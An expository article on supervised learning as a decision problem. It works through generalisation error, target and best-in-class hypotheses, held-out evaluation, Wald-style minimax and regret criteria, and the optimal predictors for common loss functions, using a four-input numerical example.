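# Supervised learning as a decision problem: generalisation error, the target hypothesis and the best hypothesis in a restricted class

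## The parts of a supervised learning problem

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a rule for new cases from past cases whose answers are known. A bank might use records of past loans, including which borrowers repaid, to predict whether a new applicant will repay. A mail service might use messages that its users marked as spam or left alone to sort new mail. The case (the application or the message) is called the *input*, x; the answer is the *label*, y; and the rule is a function that turns an input into a prediction, ŷ.

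The mathematical theory of supervised learning treats the choice of a rule as a decision under uncertainty, because we must choose the rule before we see the cases it will be judged on. "The best rule" can mean either the best of all possible rules or the best of those the program can choose. Stating either meaning exactly requires a few definitions.

### Inputs, labels and the distribution behind them

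The theory assumes that a single probability distribution produces every pair (x, y), old or new. This *joint distribution*, D, determines how common each input is and how likely each label is given the input. In the MIT lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory*, Rosasco writes D as a product of these two factors. The factor for the inputs allows for uneven sampling, since a bank receives some kinds of application far more often than others. The factor for the labels allows for noise, because two applicants can submit identical forms and only one of them may repay. When the only labels are 0 and 1, the noise at an input is described by one number, the *label probability* η(x) (the Greek letter eta), which is the probability that the label is 1 given input x.

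A four-input example shows what D looks like in a small case. The input x is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/4, and the label is 1 with probability η(x) and 0 otherwise, where η(1) = 0.1, η(2) = 0.7, η(3) = 0.2 and η(4) = 0.9. The pair (2, 1) has probability 1/4 × 0.7 = 0.175, the pair (2, 0) has probability 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.075, and D consists of eight such probabilities. Someone who knew all eight would still mispredict some labels, because an input of 2, for example, has the label 1 only 70% of the time.

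### Hypotheses and their errors

A *hypothesis* is a function from inputs to predictions. With four inputs and two possible predictions, there are 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses. A learning program, or *learner*, rarely chooses from all possible functions. It chooses from a fixed set, or is at least judged against one, called the *hypothesis class*, F. *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025), the notes for a University of British Columbia course, lists linear predictors, decision trees of a certain depth and neural networks of a certain architecture as common choices. In the four-input example, F contains five threshold rules of the form "predict 1 if x ≥ t", for t = 1 to 5. The rule with t = 1 always predicts 1, the rule with t = 5 always predicts 0, and the other three switch from 0 to 1 once as x increases.

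Comparing hypotheses requires an *error function* d(y, ŷ), which measures how bad it is to predict ŷ when the label is y. The simplest is the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Other error functions give some mistakes a larger value than others, as a hospital would for a missed disease compared with a false alarm. The choice of error function can change which hypothesis is best.

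The error function scores one prediction. What matters to the bank is how a rule does on the run of future cases, and for this Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, take the expected score on a new pair from D. This is the *generalisation error* of a hypothesis f:

er(f) = E[d(Y, f(X))], where the pair (X, Y) comes from D.

Under the 0-1 error, the generalisation error of f is the probability that f gets the next label wrong. For the threshold rule with t = 2, which predicts 0 at input 1 and 1 everywhere else, the sum is as follows.

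| Input x | η(x) | Prediction | Chance of a mistake | Times 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to 0.325, so this rule mispredicts about one label in three. Well over half of this error comes from x = 3, where the rule predicts 1 although the label is 0 four times in five. Predicting 0 there would reduce the error, but a threshold rule that predicts 1 at x = 2 must also predict 1 at x = 3.

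That obstacle is why there are two optima. The *target hypothesis* is a function with the smallest generalisation error among all functions, here all sixteen. Its error is called the Bayes error, and no predictor can have a smaller one. The *best-in-class hypothesis* is a member of F with the smallest generalisation error in F, here the best of five. The two coincide when F contains a target hypothesis, and otherwise they can differ. Kamalaruban and Williamson make the best-in-class hypothesis the learner's goal and assume that F has one. A finite class such as our five rules always does, but an infinite class may only have members whose errors get closer and closer to some value without reaching it.

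### Why training error flatters

The calculations so far used a table that the learner does not have. The distribution D is fixed but unknown, meaning that the learner has no access to η or to the frequencies of the inputs. It has only a *sample* of n pairs, each drawn independently from D. In most applications nobody else has D either. The generalisation error of the bank's rule has a definite value, but no one at the bank can look it up.

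The obvious estimate of er(f) is the *training error*, the average of d over the sample. If f was fixed before seeing the data, the expected value of d on each pair is er(f), so the average has the same expected value and converges to er(f) as n grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, begin from this fact, which is Bernoulli's theorem about a single event, and then raise the difficulty that many applications require judging a whole class of events at once from the same sample. A learner faces this difficulty because it scores all its candidate rules on the same pairs and keeps the one that scores best.

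Suppose the learner picks the member of F with the smallest training error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The chosen hypothesis scores best partly by luck, which tends to make its training error too low. On every sample, its training error is at most that of any fixed g in F, so its average training error over samples is at most er(g). If g is the best-in-class hypothesis, this bound is the lowest generalisation error in F. The chosen hypothesis's own generalisation error is at least that value, because it also belongs to F.

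The four-input example shows how far training error can fall below generalisation error. Suppose the sample contains each input exactly once (independent draws would often repeat an input, but this simplifies the calculation). The labels are 0, 1, 1, 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9, about 0.11. The rule with t = 2 then has a training error of 0 and a generalisation error of 0.325. Over all sixteen patterns of labels, weighted by their probabilities, the smallest training error in the class averages 0.154. None of the sixteen possible functions, which include the five rules in the class, has a generalisation error that low.

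Larger classes widen the gap between training error and test error. Sutherland fits polynomials of rising degree to a few data points around a cubic curve, using the squared distance between prediction and label as the error. At degree 3 the training error is 0.23 and the error on fresh test points is 0.34. At degree 9 they are 0.07 and 3.08. At degree 14 the curve runs through the training points, so the training error is 0.00, but the test error is 778,473.09. At degree 0, however, where the fit is a flat line, the test error of 1.16 is lower than the training error of 1.85. The argument above concerns averages over samples, so a single sample can break the pattern, most easily when the class is so small that it offers little choice of hypothesis.

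### Holding data out

The remedy is to hold out some pairs before training. The learner chooses its hypothesis using only the remaining pairs, and the average error of that hypothesis is then computed on the held-out pairs. Because the choice did not depend on the held-out pairs, the hypothesis can be treated as fixed in advance with respect to them, and Bernoulli's theorem applies again. With m held-out pairs and the 0-1 error, the estimate has a standard error of √(er(1 − er)/m). For the rule with t = 2 and a hundred held-out pairs, this is √(0.325 × 0.675/100), or 0.047, so an estimate of 0.28 or 0.37 would not be unusual. With ten thousand held-out pairs, the standard error falls to 0.005.

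The learner cannot learn from held-out pairs, though. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, advises against a single held-out set when data are scarce. Cross-validation, a common alternative, splits the data into several parts and holds out each part in turn.

A machine-learning benchmark is a held-out sample that a whole field shares. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and have become the dominant way to evaluate models. The paper gives MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an example of an exhausted benchmark. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, which gives an estimated generalisation error of 0.0013, or about thirteen mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

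Sharing a test set can undermine the guarantee, which holds only for hypotheses that do not depend on the held-out pairs. Once somebody looks at a score, adjusts the model and tries again, the model does depend on those pairs, and the test error, like the training error, starts to underestimate the generalisation error. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with an example from a cartoon, in which testing enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne eventually produces one that passes the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Textbooks therefore advise locking the test set away, but the field put its test sets on the internet for everyone to use, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recounts.

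Reusing a held-out set has caused less overfitting than theory would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, while the organisers used a separate set only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, according to the Max Planck Institute's essay, the order of models on one image benchmark largely carries over to others, but their accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. A score therefore estimates er only for the D from which that test set was drawn.

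Models trained on large web crawls raise a more basic problem, because nobody can be sure which test questions were in the crawl. Any that were are not held-out data. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, argues that generative models break the traditional benchmarking paradigm even without this problem, and that they require a broader idea of generalisation. The older reasoning still holds for a predictor with one task and a clean split between training and test data.

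### What one distribution and independent draws leave out

The held-out estimate and the argument about training error both depend on the assumption that all pairs, past and future, are drawn independently from the same D. Sutherland calls this assumption "definitely not always true" but by far the most common one. According to Rosasco's slides, real data hardly ever satisfy it, but the model has still proved useful.

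Independence fails when the pairs are related. A thousand scans from fifty patients carry less information than a thousand scans from a thousand patients. A random split will also put scans of the same patient in both the training and held-out sets, so the held-out error no longer measures performance on new patients. Rosasco notes that one can relax independence without changing the framework much, for instance by letting the dependence between draws fade as they get further apart.

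Dropping the assumption of a single D is more serious. Suppose that the inputs in the four-input example are equally common during training, but afterwards input 3 has probability 0.7 and each of the others has probability 0.1. The label probabilities stay the same. The rule with t = 2 now has a generalisation error of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61, but a held-out sample from the old D will still give an estimate of about 0.325, and a larger sample won't correct it. The bank has this problem from the start. It only learns whether people repay if it lends them money, so its records come from approved applicants, but its rule has to judge all applicants.

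Rules that perform equally well under D can make different predictions on data from another distribution. Sutherland gives the example of a dataset that records a person's height in both metres and inches. A linear rule can put its weight on either column, or split it between them, and make the same predictions under D. If the inches column is wrong in a later batch of data, the rules' predictions will differ, though nothing in the original sample could distinguish them. The assumption also excludes learners whose choices affect the data they get next. Rosasco assigns such cases to other frameworks, including active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, and reinforcement learning, where its actions affect what it sees.

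### Where the formalism came from

This framework developed over roughly three decades and from two directions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, calls the three-page note of 1968 the "true beginnings" of statistical learning theory, and observes that its introduction already gives the construction of learning algorithms as a reason for wanting such theorems. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, came to the subject from the theory of computation. He asked which classes of true-or-false concepts a program can learn in a feasible number of steps, from examples with an arbitrary distribution, if it only has to be approximately correct with high probability. His definition assumes that some member of the class produces the labels, so that member makes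 no errors and is both the target and the best in the class. In 1992 David Haussler recast Valiant's model in terms of statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald had founded, and no longer required labels to follow from inputs by a fixed rule. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, based their model on Haussler's. They aimed to assume as little as possible about the target, hence "agnostic", and measured the learner against the best member of what they called a touchstone class, which is the role that F plays here. They still assumed that the examples were independent, and said so. They also found strong evidence that, without any assumption about the target, even rather simple classes are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

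## Writing the problem as a decision against an unknown distribution

Haussler could apply decision theory to learning because Wald had stated it so generally. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) covers any situation in which someone must choose among several decisions and the best choice depends on a probability distribution that they know only in part. In one of the book's examples, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods and wants to accept it only if the proportion of defective units, p, is below some value p₀. Checking every unit would be too expensive, so the inspector decides from a sample. Wald assigns a loss to each combination of a true p and a decision. Accepting a bad lot incurs a loss proportional to p − p₀, rejecting a good one incurs a loss proportional to p₀ − p, and the right decision incurs no loss.

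A bank choosing a rule for its future applicants faces the same kind of decision as the inspector, except that it chooses among functions instead of between "accept" and "reject".

### The four parts of the game

Kamalaruban and Williamson write the general task as (Θ, O, A, ℓ). Θ is the set of states of the world that the learner considers possible, and each state θ determines a probability distribution P_θ. O is the set of possible observations, and A is the set of possible actions. The *decision loss* ℓ gives the loss ℓ(θ, a) from taking action a when the state is θ.

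1. Nature picks a state θ from Θ.
2. The learner receives n independent observations from P_θ, but does not learn θ.
3. The learner picks an action a from A.
4. The learner pays ℓ(θ, a).

"Nature" is a name for whatever determines the distribution. Wald treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the experimenter and Nature, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, although the economy does not set repayment rates in order to hurt the bank. This reading motivates worst-case analysis and lets Wald apply von Neumann's theorems about games. Wald's version is also broader than the four steps above. The experimenter may collect observations in stages, pay for each one, and decide after each stage whether to continue. Supervised learning usually drops this part because the sample already exists.

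In 1951, David Blackwell treated the source of information as a separate object. A Blackwell *experiment* consists of a space of observations and a family of distributions on it, one for each θ. It does not include a loss function. Kamalaruban's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations*, draws on both Wald and Blackwell. In its account, the experiment turns a state into data, a decision rule turns the data into an action, and the decision loss compares the state with the action.

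### Supervised learning as one case

Kamalaruban and Williamson obtain supervised learning by filling in the four places. Each θ stands for one candidate joint distribution of inputs and labels. An observation is an input-label pair, and n of them make up the training sample. The set of actions is the hypothesis class F, so that taking an action means committing to a whole rule, which will then make thousands of predictions. The decision loss is the generalisation error of that rule in that state:

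ℓ(θ, f) = er(f), computed with D = P_θ.

This formula contains two functions that are easy to confuse, particularly since many authors call both of them "the loss". The error function d takes a label and a prediction, and can be computed from those alone. The decision loss ℓ takes a distribution P_θ and a function, and averages d over pairs drawn from P_θ, so computing it requires knowing the distribution. For the threshold rule t = 2 in the four-input example, ℓ is 0.325. The value of ℓ depends on how often each input occurs, but d does not.

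In a smaller game, d itself is the decision loss. Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, describe how to fit prediction into Blackwell's scheme by letting the unknown state be the label of a single case. Nature picks y, an input x is drawn from the distribution of inputs with that label, and the statistician guesses y. States and actions are both labels, so d compares them directly. But this game is about one applicant, and it leaves out how common each label is, the error function, and the class of permitted rules, all of which are part of the learner's problem. The bank chooses a rule in the larger game, where the unknown is the entire distribution.

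### The loss table

When Θ and F are both finite, the decision loss is a table. Let the four-input example have two possible states. In both, the label probabilities are the familiar 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. In state θ₁ the four inputs are equally common, and in state θ₂ they have probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The rule t = 4, which predicts 1 only at input 4, has the following loss in θ₂:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47.

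The other entries come from the same sum.

| Rule | Loss in θ₁ | Loss in θ₂ | Larger of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.525 | 0.37 | 0.525 | 0.4475 |
| t = 2 | 0.325 | 0.29 | 0.325 | 0.3075 |
| t = 3 | 0.425 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.4775 |
| t = 4 | 0.275 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.3725 |
| t = 5 | 0.475 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.5525 |

Someone who knew the state would choose the rule with the smallest entry in that state's column, which is t = 4 in θ₁ and t = 2 in θ₂. A learner who does not know the state has to compare rows, each of which is a pair of numbers. The rule t = 2 beats t = 1, t = 3 and t = 5 in both states, so there is no reason to use any of those three. Wald would call t = 2 "uniformly better" than each of them. Neither t = 2 nor t = 4 is uniformly better than the other, because each beats the other in one state.

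The *Bayesian* criterion uses a prior, which gives each state a probability, and ranks the rules by their average loss. With equal probabilities, t = 2 has the smallest average loss, as the last column shows. If θ₁ has probability w, the average loss is 0.29 + 0.035w for t = 2 and 0.47 − 0.195w for t = 4, so t = 4 is better once w exceeds about 0.783. The *minimax* criterion uses no prior and ranks the rules by their largest loss. The best rule is then t = 2, with a largest loss of 0.325. Kamalaruban and Williamson recommend the Bayesian approach when the decision maker has some intuition about θ, and the minimax approach when the decision maker has no prior knowledge of it.

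The minimax loss can be lower if the learner may randomise. Wald allows this, as do Kamalaruban and Williamson. If the learner picks t = 4 with probability 0.152 and t = 2 otherwise, the expected loss is about 0.317 in either state, below the 0.325 that t = 2 guarantees. According to a University of St Andrews biography, Wald's research in the short time he had left after the book came out centred on the role of randomisation.

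In game theory, a prior over states is a mixed strategy for nature, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* puts it. Kamalaruban proves that for a finite Θ, and under mild conditions on A and ℓ, the smallest worst-case loss equals the best Bayesian loss maximised over all priors. In the example, the least favourable prior gives θ₁ probability 0.783. Both surviving rules then have an average loss of 0.317, which equals the loss that randomising guarantees.

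### Regret, and what it compares with

A loss of 0.325 may be poor or excellent, depending on what was achievable. *Regret* subtracts the best achievable loss in the same state:

regret of f in state θ = ℓ(θ, f) − the smallest value of ℓ(θ, g) over all g in the comparison set.

Regret depends on which functions a rule is compared with. In their general definition, Kamalaruban and Williamson compare with the best available action, which for supervised learning means the best member of F. By that measure, t = 2 has a regret of 0.325 − 0.275 = 0.05 in θ₁. For classification with unequal costs for the two kinds of mistake, they compare with the best of all functions. In the four-input example, the best function predicts 1 at inputs 2 and 4 and 0 at inputs 1 and 3. Its error in θ₁ is 0.175, so the regret of t = 2 becomes 0.325 − 0.175 = 0.15. The additional 0.10 is the gap between the best threshold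 rule and the target hypothesis, which a learner confined to threshold rules cannot remove.

The two versions agree only when F contains a target hypothesis for the given state. Kamalaruban and Williamson guarantee this in their main theorem by including in Θ only states whose target lies in F. This is a substantive restriction on nature, which Kearns and colleagues designed their agnostic model to avoid.

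A third way to rank rules is the *minimax-regret* criterion, which picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. According to Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Leonard Savage suggested it in a 1951 review of Wald's book, and also criticised minimax as "ultrapessimistic". In the table above the two criteria agree, since t = 2 has a largest regret of 0.05 and t = 4 has 0.18. They disagree if we add a third state, θ₃, in which the inputs are equally common and the labels are nearly coin tosses, with label probability 0.48 at input 3 and 0.5 elsewhere. In θ₃, t = 2 has a loss of 0.505 and t = 4 has 0.495, so minimax switches to t = 4. This lowers the loss by one percentage point in θ₃, where every rule is nearly useless, but raises it by eighteen in θ₂. Minimax regret still picks t = 2.

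Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret for this sort of reason, since a rule with a small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state on the list. They accept the Bayesian criterion where there is a credible basis for the prior. The Bayesian ranking is the same for loss and for regret, whatever the comparison set, because subtracting the best loss in each state lowers every rule's average by the same amount. The minimax-regret ranking can change with the comparison set, because moving from F to all functions raises the regrets by a different amount in each state (0.10 in θ₁ and 0.06 in θ₂).

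### Adding the sample

So far the learner has chosen without data. A *learning rule* is a function from samples to hypotheses, and its *risk* in state θ is its expected decision loss over the samples that θ might produce:

R(θ, A) = E[ℓ(θ, A(S))], where S consists of n independent pairs from P_θ.

Here A stands for the learning rule, not the set of actions. Elsewhere in machine learning, "risk" often means the generalisation error of one fixed predictor, as in "empirical risk minimisation". Learning rules now replace hypotheses as the rows of the table, and the same three criteria apply.

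In the example with θ₁ and θ₂, three observations are enough to lower the worst-case risk from 0.317 to 0.304. Suppose the learner chooses t = 4 if none of the three inputs is a 2, and t = 2 otherwise. Under θ₁ the sample lacks a 2 with probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.422, so the risk is 0.325 − 0.05 × 0.422 ≈ 0.304. Under θ₂ that probability is 0.4³ = 0.064, so the risk is 0.29 + 0.18 × 0.064 ≈ 0.302. The finite-sample bounds discussed later describe how fast the worst-case risk can fall as n grows, for a whole class and a large Θ.

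A worst-case criterion can also change how a learner uses its data. Dominitz and Manski cite a 1950 result of Hodges and Lehmann on predicting an outcome between 0 and 1 under squared error, with no inputs and N random observations. The minimax-regret prediction is (m√N + ½)/(√N + 1), where m is the sample average. If 90 of 100 borrowers repaid, the prediction is 0.864 instead of 0.9. Pulling the estimate towards ½ reduces regret slightly when the true share is near the middle, where the sample average has its largest regret, and increases it by more when the true share is extreme. With 100 observations, the largest regret falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0021.

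Dominitz and Manski want this kind of calculation to replace validation on held-out data. A held-out set tests one predictor, trained on one sample, in one population, whereas risk covers every sample the learner might have received and every state in Θ. They concede that the computation is often demanding and that no general method exists for finding the best learning rule. The calculation also requires someone to specify Θ, and a guarantee over Θ is of little use if the true state is not in Θ. A held-out estimate does not require Θ, provided that the held-out pairs come from the population in which the predictor will be used.

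### What small changes do to a problem

The game allows for many distributions, but it is sometimes more convenient to fix one and ask what happens when the problem changes slightly. Mémoli and colleagues define a supervised learning problem as a set of inputs, a set of labels, a joint distribution, an error function and a class of predictors, written here as (X, Y, D, d, F). The definition includes neither a method for choosing a predictor nor a set of possible states. Each column of the loss table, together with the error function and the class, is a separate problem in this sense.

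Each problem has a *constrained Bayes risk*, the lowest generalisation error that members of F attain or approach. It is 0.275 in θ₁ and 0.29 in θ₂. If F contains every function, this risk equals the Bayes error.

Mémoli and colleagues define a distance between two problems. They match the predictors of one problem with those of the other, so that every predictor has at least one partner. They also match the cases, using a joint distribution whose marginals are the two problems' own distributions. For each pair of matched predictors, they average the absolute difference between the predictors' errors over the matched cases, and then take the largest of these averages. The distance is the smallest value this maximum can have over all choices of matchings. Two versions of a problem that differ only in form, such as linear regression with and without an added column of ones, are at distance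 zero.

Their stability theorem states that the constrained Bayes risks of two problems differ by no more than the distance between the problems. This is helpful because the distance is often easy to bound:

- If only D changes and the error function never exceeds 1, the distance is at most the total variation between the old and new distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Between θ₁ and θ₂ this is 0.35, from the event that the input is 2.
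- If the training data miss part of the population altogether, the distance under the 0-1 error is at most the probability of the missing part.
- If a binary label is replaced by a fair coin toss with probability ε, the distance under the 0-1 error is at most ε/2.

Since the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the total distance caused by several defects is at most the sum of their individual bounds. A problem with a small sampling bias and a little label noise is therefore still close to the original one.

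The theorem limits how much the best achievable error can change, but it doesn't identify the predictor that achieves it. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the constrained Bayes risk by only 0.015, well within the bound of 0.35, but the error of t = 4, the best rule under θ₁, rises from 0.275 to 0.47. If the total variation distance between two distributions is δ, the 0-1 error of any fixed rule changes by at most δ, so a rule that was the best in F before the shift has a regret of at most 2δ afterwards. This is a useful guarantee when δ = 0.01 but a very weak one when δ = 0.35. Random relabelling does less harm than the distance suggests, because it changes every rule's error from er to (1 − ε)er + ε/2, which leaves the rules in the same order.

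### When D is the wrong distribution

Supervised learning as set out above uses P_θ both to generate the training sample and to compute the loss. The game does not require this, since ℓ can be any function of the state and the action. Three common mistakes in stating a problem come from assuming that the same distribution is used for both when it is not.

The first is to let D describe a convenient sample. Dominitz and Manski deal with this by making each state a pair of populations, one that produces the training data and one in which the predictions will be used. They work out the consequences for the prediction of a single average under squared error, when some outcomes are never observed. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of all applicants would repay, but it approves only 80% of them. The rejected 20% might all have repaid, or none of them, so the true share can lie anywhere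 in an interval of width 0.2 even if the bank knows the approved group perfectly. The sensible prediction is the midpoint of that interval. With K approved applicants on record, its maximum regret is

¼ × (0.8²/K + 0.2²).

This is 0.0116 for K = 100 and 0.0100 for K = 10,000. A hundred times more data barely reduces it, because the second term does not depend on K. A prediction based on a random sample of 25 applicants, all of whom received loans, would also have a maximum regret of 0.01. The usual practice is to report the share of approved applicants who repaid, which does worse. If everyone approved repays and nobody rejected would have, that prediction is off by 0.2, and its regret is 0.04. The bank can shrink the interval only by collecting outcomes for rejected applicants or by defending an assumption about them, for instance that at least half would have repaid.

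A second mistake is to use labels that record a stand-in for what the user cares about. In state θ₂, suppose label 1 should mean that a patient has a disease, but the records show only whether a doctor diagnosed it. If half the cases at input 2 go undiagnosed, the recorded probability of label 1 there is 0.35 instead of 0.7. Measured against the records, t = 4 has an error of 0.26, the lowest of the five, and t = 2 has an error of 0.50. Measured against the disease, t = 4 has an error of 0.47 and t = 2 has an error of 0.29. Held-out data will not reveal the problem, because the held-out labels come from the same records and will again give t = 4 an error of about 0.26. The stability theorem does not help either. It correctly implies that the best achievable error barely changes (from 0.29 to 0.26), but the rule that attains it is now the wrong one.

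Finally, predictions can change the distribution they are meant to predict. The game excludes this, because nature chooses θ before the learner chooses a rule. Suppose the distribution is again θ₂, but label 1 now means that a patient falls ill within a year, and the hospital gives preventive treatment to everyone for whom the rule predicts illness. Suppose also that the treatment works only at input 2, where it lowers the probability of illness from 0.7 to 0.4. On data from before the rule was in use, t = 2 looks best, with an error of 0.29. Once the hospital adopts it, patients at input 2 receive treatment, most of them stay well, and the error rises to 0.47. This happens because the treatment helps patients, which suggests that the 0-1 error was a poor measure of the hospital's aims. If the hospital retrains on the new data, t = 4 looks best, again with an error of 0.29. But under t =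 4 nobody at input 2 receives treatment, so the illness rate there returns to 0.7 and the error is again 0.47. With continued retraining, the hospital alternates between the two rules, and each has an error of 0.47 in use.

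## Choosing the error function and deriving the target hypothesis

A user such as the hospital chooses the error function d to express what it wants from a rule. Together, d and the distribution D determine the target hypothesis. For most common error functions, we can write the target as a formula in terms of D. This formula shows what a learner would approach with unlimited data and no restriction on its hypotheses.

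### One input at a time

With a thousand inputs and two labels there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, but nobody has to search them all, because the problem splits into one small problem per input. Fix an input x, and write er(a | x) for the expected error of predicting the value a there:

er(a | x) = E[d(Y, a) | X = x].

Rosasco (2025), in *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels*, calls this the inner risk at x. The generalisation error of a function f is the average of er(f(x) | x) over the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The target then follows in three steps.

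1. At each x, let f*(x) be a value of a that makes er(a | x) as small as possible.
2. Take any other function f. At every x, er(f*(x) | x) is at most er(f(x) | x), because no value does better than f*(x) there.
3. Averaging over x preserves the inequality, so er(f*) ≤ er(f).

The argument works because we can choose the prediction at each input separately. A restricted class such as the threshold rules does not allow this, so its best member usually has no such formula.

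Step 1 also needs a smallest value to exist. One always exists when there are finitely many possible predictions, but may not otherwise. Suppose that the prediction is the probability that the label is 1, strictly between 0 and 1, that the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label, and that the label at x is always 1. Then 0.99 is better than 0.9, 0.999 is better still, and no prediction is best. In such cases, predictors can approach the Bayes error but not reach it. For predictions that are probability distributions over a finite set of labels, Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that a minimum exists if d is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the error at any prediction is no higher than any limit of the errors at predictions approaching it.

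The separate choices must also together form a measurable function, so that events such as "f(X) = 1" have a probability. Every function on a finite set of inputs is measurable, but with a continuum of inputs, some choices could produce a function whose generalisation error is undefined. Bao and Takatsu show that a measurable choice exists if d is continuous, and remark that earlier work had used this fact without proving it.

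The target hypothesis may not be unique. If two values minimise er(a | x), the target can take either without changing its error. When η(x) is exactly ½, for example, Kamalaruban and Williamson predict 1 and MIT's *Classification Fundamentals* predicts 0, and both rules are optimal. For finitely many labels, Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Decisions*, breaks ties by choosing the label with the smallest number. Changing the target's values on a set of inputs with probability zero also leaves its error unchanged.

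### Targets for the common error functions

Some differences between error functions don't show up when labels are 0 or 1, so we start with a numerical label. Suppose deliveries to a certain address take 2 days with probability 0.4, and 3, 4 or 20 days with probability 0.2 each. The problem is to find the best single prediction of the delivery time.

Under the 0-1 error, er(a | x) is 1 minus the probability of a, so the target is the most probable label, here 2 days. This error function suits categories but is useless for a label that varies continuously, because every prediction is then wrong with probability 1.

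Under the squared error, (y − a)², let m(x) be the mean of the label at x. Expanding the square gives

er(a | x) = (variance of Y at x) + (a − m(x))²,

since the cross term averages to zero. The minimum is at a = m(x), so the target is the conditional mean, here 6.2 days. Averaging over inputs, Györfi obtains er(f) = er(m) + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]. The excess error of f is therefore its mean squared distance from the target.

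The quantile loss is α per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high, for some α between 0 and 1. Raising the prediction a by a tiny step reduces the loss by α times the step when the label Y is above a, and increases it by (1 − α) times the step otherwise. Raising a therefore lowers the expected loss as long as α·P(Y > a) is greater than (1 − α)·P(Y ≤ a), which simplifies to P(Y ≤ a) < α. The best prediction is the α-quantile, the point where P(Y ≤ a) first reaches α. With α = 0.9, lateness is penalised nine times as heavily as earliness, and the target is 20 days.

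The absolute error |y − a| is twice the quantile loss with α = ½, so its target is the median, 3 days. With α = 0.8, every prediction from 4 to 20 days is optimal, because P(Y ≤ a) is exactly 0.8 throughout that range. A predictor can therefore have zero excess error and still be 16 days from another target. For this reason, Steinwart and Christmann, in *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median*, need a condition on D to conclude that a predictor with a small excess error is close to the quantile.

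Under the log loss, the prediction is a whole probability distribution q over the labels, and the error is −ln q(y), where y is the label that occurs. With two labels, q is one number, the predicted probability of label 1, and

er(q | x) = −η(x) ln q − (1 − η(x)) ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = η(x). With more than two labels, the same result holds because the excess error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and q, which is zero only when they are equal. The target is therefore the full conditional distribution of the label. An error function is *proper* if the true distribution minimises its expected value, and *strictly proper* if no other distribution does. Bao and Takatsu note that the cross-entropy loss popular in deep learning is essentially the log loss.

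With 0-1 labels, the conditional mean is the label probability η(x), so η(x) is also the target under the squared error. The expected absolute error of a prediction a between 0 and 1 is η(x)(1 − a) + (1 − η(x))a. This is linear in a, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, and scoring probability predictions with the absolute error rewards rounding them.

### Unequal costs

Kamalaruban and Williamson give a missed 1 the cost 1 − c and a false alarm the cost c, for some c between 0 and 1. Predicting 0 at x has the expected cost (1 − c)η(x), and predicting 1 has the expected cost c(1 − η(x)). Predicting 1 is at least as good when (1 − c)η(x) ≥ c(1 − η(x)), which simplifies to

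η(x) ≥ c.

If a false alarm has loss A and a miss has loss B, in any unit, the threshold is A/(A + B). Meilă (2023), in *Prediction*, gives the example of an HIV test with a loss of 1 for a false positive and 100 for a false negative. The threshold is 1/101, so the best rule flags everyone whose probability of infection is above about 1%. A bank that loses 1,000 on a default and forgoes 100 by turning away a good borrower should lend only if the probability of repayment is at least 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

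With c = 0.15, the target in the four-input example predicts 0, 1, 1, 1, because η(3) = 0.2 is now above the threshold. This is the threshold rule t = 2. Under the 0-1 error, that rule was wrong 32.5% of the time, and another of the five threshold rules did better. Under the unequal costs its error is 0.066, and none of the sixteen functions has a lower error. Whether F contains a target therefore depends on d as well as on D.

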